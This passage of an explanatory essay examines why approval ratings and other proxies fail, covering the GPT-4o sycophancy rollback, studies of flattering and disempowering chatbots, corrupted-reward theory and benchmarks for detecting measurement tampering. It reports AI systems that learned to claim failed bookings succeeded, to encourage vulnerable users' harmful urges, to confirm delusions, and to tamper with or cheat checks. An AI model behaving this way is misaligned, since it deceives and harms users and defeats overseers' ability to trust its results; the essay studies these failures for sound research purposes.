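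The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the assistant's memory of past conversations and recent data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank reply scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The frank reply scores higher until w passes one third, after which training favours flattery. Several adjustments that each seem harmless can together cross a threshold like this.

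OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

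The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback therefore helped expose the problem, although it had also supported releasing the update.

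In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it also committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to blocking a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much of the change that signal caused.

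Journalists reported on people who seemed to have lost touch with reality while using ChatGPT. In Rolling Stone, relatives described people who believed they had "awakened" chatbots that supported their religious delusions. Some of these cases began before the update, according to Techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, so the update can't have caused them, though earlier versions may have made them worse. A New York Times article about users whose conversations sent them "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode. In August 2025, CNN reported on a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide.

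These are relatives' accounts and plaintiffs' allegations, and they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, since someone already becoming delusional may seek out a chatbot that never objects. OpenAI's admission is firmer evidence, but it concerns how the model behaved, not what happened to any particular user.

### Training on simulated approval

In 2024, before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues studied the effects of training a chat assistant on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. Other language models simulated the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

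In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs again, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

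The researchers then made most of the therapy users respond badly when the model encouraged their harmful urges. Only a minority rewarded the encouragement, and their background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

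Targeting on this scale is hard to detect. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 13% chance of seeing none of them. If approval in the targeted 2% rises from 20% to 90%, the overall rate rises by 1.4 points, which looks like a modest improvement.

Adding safety training throughout the process barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

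The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful advice, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such users but doesn't measure how many exist. Current assistants are also far more capable than the model in the experiment, which could make them better at recognising vulnerable people and at avoiding harm to them.

### Flattering advice and real quarrels

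Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure may not describe current assistants.

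In three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive approving or disapproving replies. Two experiments used imagined disputes from the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of approval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
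|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Replies were randomly assigned, so the approval itself caused both the higher ratings and the reduced willingness to make amends. Participants with imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person, and they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after disapproval and 50% after approval. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI instead of a person lowered their trust in it, but didn't significantly reduce its effect on their judgement.

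*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, gives the instructions for the live chats. One version of the assistant had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither was a tactful adviser who could see both sides, so people may have preferred flattery only to condemnation. No outsider had judged the conflicts discussed in the live chats, so some people who felt less guilty afterward may have been right to. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because the forum had already judged the poster to be in the wrong. All three experiments measured what people felt or intended after a single exchange, not whether they later reconciled.

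### Ratings before and after people act

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest, so no researcher had to read the conversations.

The researchers looked for three ways an assistant could disempower a user: by distorting their beliefs, by replacing their moral judgement with its own, or by taking over decisions that should reflect their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of harm. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Anthropic puts the figures at 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

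In the severe cases of distorted belief, Claude replied "CONFIRMED" when people described plots against them or claimed to be prophets. In severe cases of the other kinds, it declared partners "toxic" or wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word. Users usually asked for these replies and seldom objected.

To study approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations:

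| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

This pattern suggests that people turn against bad advice after acting on it, but the two columns describe different conversations, and the study didn't follow the same users over time. The researchers also identified harmful actions partly by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" about a message that Claude had drafted. People who express regret will naturally give lower ratings, so this method of identifying cases produces part of the reversal. Someone who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation wouldn't appear in the second column.

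The result for beliefs is more worrying. People who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, even though some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Signs of adopted false beliefs were also more than twice as common in the December sample as signs of harmful actions (0.048% of conversations against 0.018%), so ratings were less able to reveal the more common of the two harms.

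Training on a preference model may be less dangerous than training on thumbs ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the best. The share of selected replies that were disempowering changed little as the number of candidates grew. M(h) is therefore roughly flat for this score, which neither rewards the harm nor detects it.

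### Which preferences should count

In all these cases the assistant can influence the person who supplies its reward. It can earn a better score by serving someone's preferences or by changing them. Suppose a woman is angry with her sister but values their relationship. A frank assistant helps her understand the sister's side, and they make up. A flattering assistant agrees with her for weeks, until she cares more about being right than about her sister, and she breaks off contact. She might score the two results out of 10 like this:

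| | Frank assistant, sisters make up | Flattering assistant, contact ends |
|---|---|---|
| By what she valued at the start | 8 | 2 |
| By what she values at the end | 8 | 9 |

A company that asks users to rate an assistant at the end will prefer a flattering one, which scores well because it changed their wishes to match what happened.

Judging the assistant by her original preferences would remove the reward for changing her, but would also penalise changes that people welcome. Someone who first asks how to drink without feeling guilty, and a year later is glad to be sober, got a bad result by the standards they started with. Later preferences can rest on more experience, which is a good reason to trust them when the assistant didn't manufacture them.

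A better question is how the change came about, and whether the person would accept it if they knew. Sharma and colleagues similarly hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an assistant that substitutes its own judgement may disempower them even if it is meant to help. But this is difficult to measure. Regret is one of the few visible signs, and people can regret a change only if they keep some of their earlier values, so the more completely an assistant changes someone, the less regret they will feel.

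A partial test would be to tell people how the assistant worked and ask them to rate it again. Cheng and colleagues told participants whether their assistant had instructions to agree or disagree, but only after the live chats and ratings. A second set of ratings would have shown how much of the approval remained after the explanation.

### Is it paternalistic to discount approval?

People usually know whether an assistant has helped them. They can tell whether the recipe worked or the letter sounded right, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude conversations from April and May 2026, and in early results a University of Oxford group found that people seemed satisfied when Claude simply helped. The group relied on Claude's own reading of the conversations to measure satisfaction, but the finding is unsurprising.

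This can be true even when the metric rewards harm. If 1% of conversations are harmful and the approval rates are 80% for those and 70% for the rest, as in the earlier example, then 98.9% of approved conversations are harmless. But 1.14% are harmful, slightly more than the 1% among all conversations. Most approved conversations are good because most conversations are good, but a thumbs-up is not evidence that a conversation is free of the harm in question.

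The objection is also a moral one, because adults are free to defer to an adviser. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't always harmful and say their results could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. A company that overrules its users' approval replaces their judgment of their own lives with its own, and it may be wrong about a religious experience or an unhappy marriage.

That is a good reason not to refuse people advice or steer them towards approved choices, but a weaker reason to train assistants on users' approval. A doctor who turns down a bonus tied to patient satisfaction doesn't override anyone's wishes, and patients can still ignore the doctor's advice. An assistant can likewise say it has heard only one side of a quarrel and leave the decision to the user. Some paternalism remains because the company still decides which assistant people can use, but it also makes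 that decision when it trains on approval.

### Later ratings, outside raters and wellbeing

Asking users to rate a conversation again after a few weeks would catch some of what immediate ratings miss, such as a message someone later regretted sending. Anthropic has suggested interviewing people after they receive guidance. But a later survey would miss users who still believe in a plot that the assistant confirmed, and those who don't reply. A company that trained on the later ratings would also reward lasting changes of mind over brief flattery, even when the change is a false belief, which is worse than the flattery.

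The advantage of outside raters is that the assistant hasn't spent weeks agreeing with them. OpenAI's testers noticed something the A/B test didn't show, and members of the Reddit forum judged half the posters differently from the models. But outsiders often hear only the user's side, and they may apply their own community's norms to someone who doesn't share them.

Language models can rate far more conversations than people can. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic rater found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was twice as high when users pushed back. Anthropic then trained new models on artificial relationship conversations, with another copy of Claude grading the replies against written principles. To test the models, Anthropic had them continue real relationship conversations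 in which older models had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. Other parts of the training had changed too, so Anthropic couldn't say how much of the improvement came from the new data.

These raters can be fooled as well. Sharma and colleagues checked the Claude model that graded replies in their preference-model test and found that it sometimes graded identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained on such a grader's scores could learn to add the phrase and keep giving the same advice.

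Measuring wellbeing comes closer to what people want from an assistant. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no clear long-term benefit to wellbeing. Questionnaires can still mislead, because someone who has come to believe they are a prophet may report feeling wonderful. Sleep, debts and contact with friends are harder to misreport, but measuring them intrudes on privacy.

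Rare harms would also be hard to detect in an average. Suppose a new version makes one user in 1,000 lose 3 points on a 10-point wellbeing scale and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average falls by 0.003 points. If scores typically vary by about 2 points between people, a trial would need about 7 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the trial instead counted people whose wellbeing dropped sharply, and 1% would have had such a drop without the new version, it would need about 160,000 users in each group. That is more than most academic researchers could recruit, but a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

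## Why the metric gives no warning, and which checks can

A thumbs-up from someone an assistant has helped looks the same as one from someone it has misled. Collecting more ratings or analysing them better won't separate the two, because the ratings don't record whether the person was helped or misled. Wellbeing surveys and outside raters can help only because they add information the ratings lack.

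### Two worlds with the same readings

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this problem mathematically. In the model, each state of the world has a true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, and an observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. If the two differ, the observed reward is corrupt.

One of their examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes, and doesn't know whether its sensor works in the shower:

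| | Observed reward | True reward if the sensor works | True reward if the shower breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot gets the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, however long it experiments. If it spends a share p of its time in the shower, then compared with a robot that knew the truth, it loses 0.5 × (1 − p) per step in the first world and 0.5 × p in the second. These losses add up to 0.5, so no strategy can guarantee a loss below 0.25 per step.

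Everitt and colleagues prove a general version by comparing the original world with one where every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that every reading stays the same. Because the readings are the same, the agent behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

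The robot's problem can arise with only one doubtful sensor, so it doesn't depend on the extreme assumption that any corruption is possible. Most of the metrics in the earlier cases had at least one such sensor. For example, a readmission rate of 17.0% could come from a hospital that kept its patients well or from one whose sickest patients died at home.

### When outside observers restore learning

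Everitt and colleagues then limit the corruption by assuming that designers have made some states safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also make the task easy by letting the agent go to any state and stay there, and by making high true rewards common. Even so, they construct cases with n risky states in which an agent that maximises observed reward has an average loss of 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.99 when n is 100. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly.

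Both fail because an ordinary learning agent observes a state's reward only while in that state. If the sensor there is broken, the agent has no other reading to check it against.

An agent can rule out more errors if it can assess one state from another. Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and the sensor is faulty in at most one of them. If the agent can assess both rooms from each, and both times finds that the first is worth 0 and the second 1, those values must be correct, because the sensor would have to be faulty in both rooms to give the same wrong result twice. If it can assess only the room it is in, the same readings leave three possibilities: the first room is worth 0 and the second 1, both are worth 0, or both are worth 1.

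Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if there are finitely many states, it can reach all of them, and it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, five observers are enough, since at least three are right and the correct ones agree. In practice, the safe state might be a laboratory where a supervisor carefully evaluates what the robot did elsewhere. The research ships off Newfoundland played a similar role when they trawled waters that the fishing fleet had left.

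The number q has to come from knowledge of how the sensors work, because the readings don't reveal it. Five sensors with the same faulty chip can all be wrong at once. The proof also assumes that the corruption stays fixed. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent's actions can change it, as when a chat assistant gradually changes its user's judgement.

An agent without outside observers can still reduce the damage by optimising less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the highest. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9 each. With four good tiles and a threshold of 0.8, the results were:

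| | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agent | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising agent | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The observed rewards were almost identical, so no one could have told from them alone which agent was doing the intended task. With only one good tile, the quantilising agent's true reward fell to 0.05 at the same threshold, and the best of the three thresholds gave 0.38. Quantilising works only when good high-scoring states outnumber corrupt ones. It would probably have helped little with the enzyme networks, where almost every network with a top score was broken.

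### How far an incomplete proxy can fall

Everitt and colleagues' result is about what an agent can learn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how much damage an agent can do if its proxy leaves out some of what people value. In their model, the true value of a state rises with every valued attribute, limited resources force trade-offs, and the proxy rises with some of the attributes but ignores the rest. They prove that maximising any such proxy eventually drives the true value below any level one cares to name, under two conditions:

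1. Going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The earlier example, with its limit of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 on happiness x and beauty y, shows what the second condition does. If the society maximises only happiness, everything depends on how low beauty can go:

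| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

In the last rows, the society destroys a great deal of beauty for almost no extra happiness. If the limit were instead x + y ≤ 10, each extra unit of happiness would remove one unit of beauty, and the true value would stay at 10 however far the society increased happiness. The first condition rules out such cases.

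Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the wellbeing of the community, and the squares of the four must add up to no more than 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. This can still be an improvement on a mediocre starting state, and in their simulation the total of all four rises at first and then falls.

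The theorem therefore doesn't show that every proxy fails. It describes what happens in the limit of optimization, and many people stop long before that or neglect attributes that can't fall below some minimum. It also covers only proxies that omit something. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that many proxies are simplified in other ways, and extends the theory to some of these.

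In one of Cross and colleagues' examples, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which causes a crash. The agent's values match theirs on the first three, but it values the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and one wrong value could still be enough to make the agent choose a crash. The example proves that such a proxy can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

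A small mistaken reward can also be enough if the agent can collect it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward for reaching a final goal and, by mistake, a twentieth as much for every step at an intermediate stage. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state, so it scores best by staying at the intermediate stage forever.

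Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two repairs. The first is to have the agent hold every omitted attribute constant, so that a suitable proxy rises only when the true value does, but this is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of the attributes. The second is to keep changing the proxy. At x = 2 and y = 4, increasing happiness takes fewer resources than increasing beauty, so maximising happiness at first raises the true value, from 6 to its maximum of 6.64. If people stop the agent at that point, they keep the whole gain. But they have to notice when beauty has become the scarcer of the two, and in a silent failure they have no measurement that would show it.

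### Telling real outcomes from faked ones

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of test cases for detecting when an AI system has interfered with several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good. In the simplest set, a short program starts with a diamond in a virtual vault, and other code then tries to steal or protect it. Three measurements check the contents' shine, their hardness and whether their printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, a thief swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock and other code overwrites the remaining two checks, so all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone.

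Roger and colleagues trained the detectors on two kinds of example. In the trusted examples, the measurements were always right. In the untrusted ones they could be wrong, and when all three measurements were positive, the diamond was missing in a fifth of cases. The training data didn't label those cases. Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it rated a real success above a fake one, so random guessing would score 50%.

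One of the better techniques used cases where the measurements disagreed. Tampering often succeeds on one measurement and fails on another, so a detector can learn the signs of tampering from these cases and look for them where every measurement is positive. This technique beat simple methods on three of the four datasets. It was still far from perfect on stories about an AI with a profit target, where some simple methods tended to rate faked successes above real ones. On the most realistic dataset, which contained computer programs that might pass their tests without being correct, none of the new techniques beat the simple methods.

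The researchers created the tampering themselves and used small models that are now several generations old. The 2026 Terminal-Wrench runs are a more realistic test because AI agents carried out the exploits. The judges in those runs missed more than a third of the cheats even when they could read the agents' reasoning.

Work on physical sensors tests for tampering more actively. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) proposes a check for radiation detectors in nuclear arms control, where a country might secretly alter the inspectors' equipment. The inspectors vary the measurement conditions and look for changes that shouldn't occur, a method that detected representative attempts at tampering. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) compared three detectors measuring the same source. Its simulated attacker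 inserted false data only during a chosen period, so the researchers set the system clock to random times within the previous week. Even untampered detectors disagreed by up to about 20 on a scale where chance alone would give about 1. An inspector therefore has to know how much untampered detectors differ before treating a difference as suspicious.

Another method is to send known signals through the suspect channel. *Recursive Binary Identification under Data Tampering and Non-Persistent Excitation* (2025) inserts a known sequence of zeros and ones into the data and compares it with what arrives. If 1,000 ones go in and 100 come out as zeros, the channel is changing about 10% of the ones. An attacker who recognises the test signals could leave them alone and alter everything else.

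### Feeding the metric damaged examples

One way to test a metric is to deliberately damage some examples and check that their scores get worse. *ChartGenEval* (Lin, 2026) did this with scores for computer-generated levels in a rhythm game, where players hit notes in time with a song. Two common scores improved with the damage.

The first was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next note, so a lower score usually counts as better. Lin rewrote levels made by people so that they repeated common patterns, and average perplexity fell from 9.44 to 5.98, or 37%. The fall was nearly as large when a separate model did the scoring, so the result didn't depend on using one model for both jobs. The second was self-similarity, which is meant to capture musical structure. It rose by 62% when Lin replaced the notes with one four-note pattern repeated throughout.

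Lin also required any accepted score to get worse as the damage increased and to stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving the song and its notes together by one second. Seven scores did so on 80 songs that Lin had not used to design them. Some faults could be detected only with outside information. Shifting every note by 60 milliseconds barely changed the main scores based only on the notes, because the gaps between notes stayed the same, but comparing the notes with the song's own beat revealed the shift.

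The test is easy to run on software because a program can damage thousands of examples automatically. To test a hospital metric, analysts could take a hospital's real discharge records, mark 50 of the sickest patients as having died at home, remove their readmissions and recalculate the rate. This would have exposed the flaw in Medicare's metric before any hospital faced a penalty.

Testing a metric on deliberately damaged examples misses any kind of damage that nobody thought to try. One of Lin's seven accepted scores is the share of notes that fall on the beat, and Lin points out that deleting the badly timed notes improves it. The score passed because the tests moved notes but didn't remove them. Testers should also increase the damage until the subject no longer works at all, because the load balancer penalised mild faults and rewarded only complete failure.

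### A second measure with different weaknesses

A second measure can catch damage that nobody anticipated, but only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether its answers were right. To detect over-optimisation, they also tracked how much each response looked like a lawyer's work, but they measured this with the same three features as the reward.

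On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% while the diagnostic rose from 0.84 to 0.98, which would look like an improvement to anyone who mistook the diagnostic for a measure of quality. Before training, diagnostic scores varied widely between responses. Afterwards, nearly all of them were close to the maximum, so they could no longer help anyone pick out the bad responses.

Most of the fall in accuracy came from responses that contained no answer. The reward increased with response length, even beyond the 256-token limit, and the instructions put the answer at the end, where the limit could cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

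Comparing the answers with an answer key gave an early warning. Less than a tenth of the way through training, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions had fallen from 50% after 15 updates to 33% after 45, while the diagnostic kept rising.

A check that differs from the reward can still miss the problem. Sahoo and Shenk also checked whether the model's citations had a plausible form, and all 12 case names they extracted from the trained model's responses on the smaller set passed. Five of the 12 were "Boxx v. Long", which suggests a memorised pattern. Only a search of a legal database could show which cases exist.

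Suppose two measures each miss a certain harm 10% of the time. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it 1% of the time, but if the misses have the same cause, the second measure adds nothing. Agreement on healthy subjects doesn't show which is true, because even two measures with the same flaw will agree when nothing is wrong. Analysts can find out by testing both measures on damaged examples.

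A second measure usually requires collecting better information, such as expert judgements or data from research voyages, though a small sample may be enough. Fewer than 200 problems with known answers were enough to show when majority-vote training had started to fail. When the two measures conflict, someone also has to work out which is wrong. If managers add the second measure to the target, the optimiser will start to exploit that measure's weaknesses too, so at least one good measure should stay out of the target.

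### Scoring the dead and the missing in advance

Some harmed subjects have no score. If a trial measures how well patients walk after six months, a patient who died after two months has no result, and it makes little sense to ask what the result would have been. Trial statisticians call this truncation by death.

Leaving patients who die out of an average can make a lethal drug look beneficial. Suppose 100 patients receive usual care and 100 similar patients receive a new drug. Each group has 60 robust patients, who score 8 out of 10 for walking, and 40 frail ones, who score 3. The drug doesn't change anyone's walking, but it kills 20 of the frail patients. The survivors' average walking score is (60 × 8 + 40 × 3) ÷ 100 = 6.0 with usual care and (60 × 8 + 20 × 3) ÷ 80 = 6.75 with the drug.

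One solution is to estimate the drug's effect only on people who would survive with either treatment. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin described this general approach in 2002. Here those people are the 60 robust patients and 20 of the frail ones, who average 6.75 with either treatment, so the survivor-only effect is correctly zero. But nobody can identify these people directly. In the usual-care group, the 20 frail patients whom the drug would have killed look like the other 20, so the estimate depends on assumptions that researchers can't fully test with the data. The estimate also leaves out the deaths, so researchers have to report them alongside it.

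A ranked composite includes the deaths. Researchers decide before the trial that any survivor ranks above anyone who died, and that survivors rank by their walking scores. They then compare every patient on the drug with every patient in usual care, which gives 10,000 pairs. The drug patient does better in 2,400 pairs and worse in 3,200, and the rest are ties. The win ratio, which is wins divided by losses, is 0.75, so the drug is harmful by this measure.

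Unlike the hospital composite, which counts death and readmission as equal failures, this method ranks death as worse, but it doesn't account for how much worse. Suppose the drug also raises the robust patients' score from 8 to 9. Each of them now beats all 100 patients in usual care, so the drug wins 6,000 pairs and still loses 3,200. The win ratio rises to about 1.9, although the drug still kills 20 people and gives 60 others only one extra point. Researchers therefore also need to show deaths and walking scores separately.

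The same choice arises when a model doesn't answer. Sahoo and Shenk's results look very different depending on how one treats the missing answers:

| Treatment of missing answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 55.6% correct | 65.7% correct |
| Count them as wrong | 50.0% correct | 7.2% correct |
| Count them as 0, right answers as +1 and wrong ones as −1 | +0.10 on average | +0.03 on average |

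The training looks successful in the first row, but that result rests on only about 35 answers, and the same figure fell on the smaller set. The last row might suit a legal adviser whose wrong answers do more damage than giving no answer. Any of these rules could be reasonable for some purpose, so researchers should choose one before they see the results.

Missing patients should be counted differently from those who died, since many of them may be well. If a clinic follows up 80 of its 100 patients and 60 are well, the true share who are well is between 60% and 80%, depending on the 20 who are missing. The clinic can report that range without more data, but narrowing it requires tracing those patients. A rule for scoring deaths is also useless if nobody records them, as with deaths at home in New York's hospital data.
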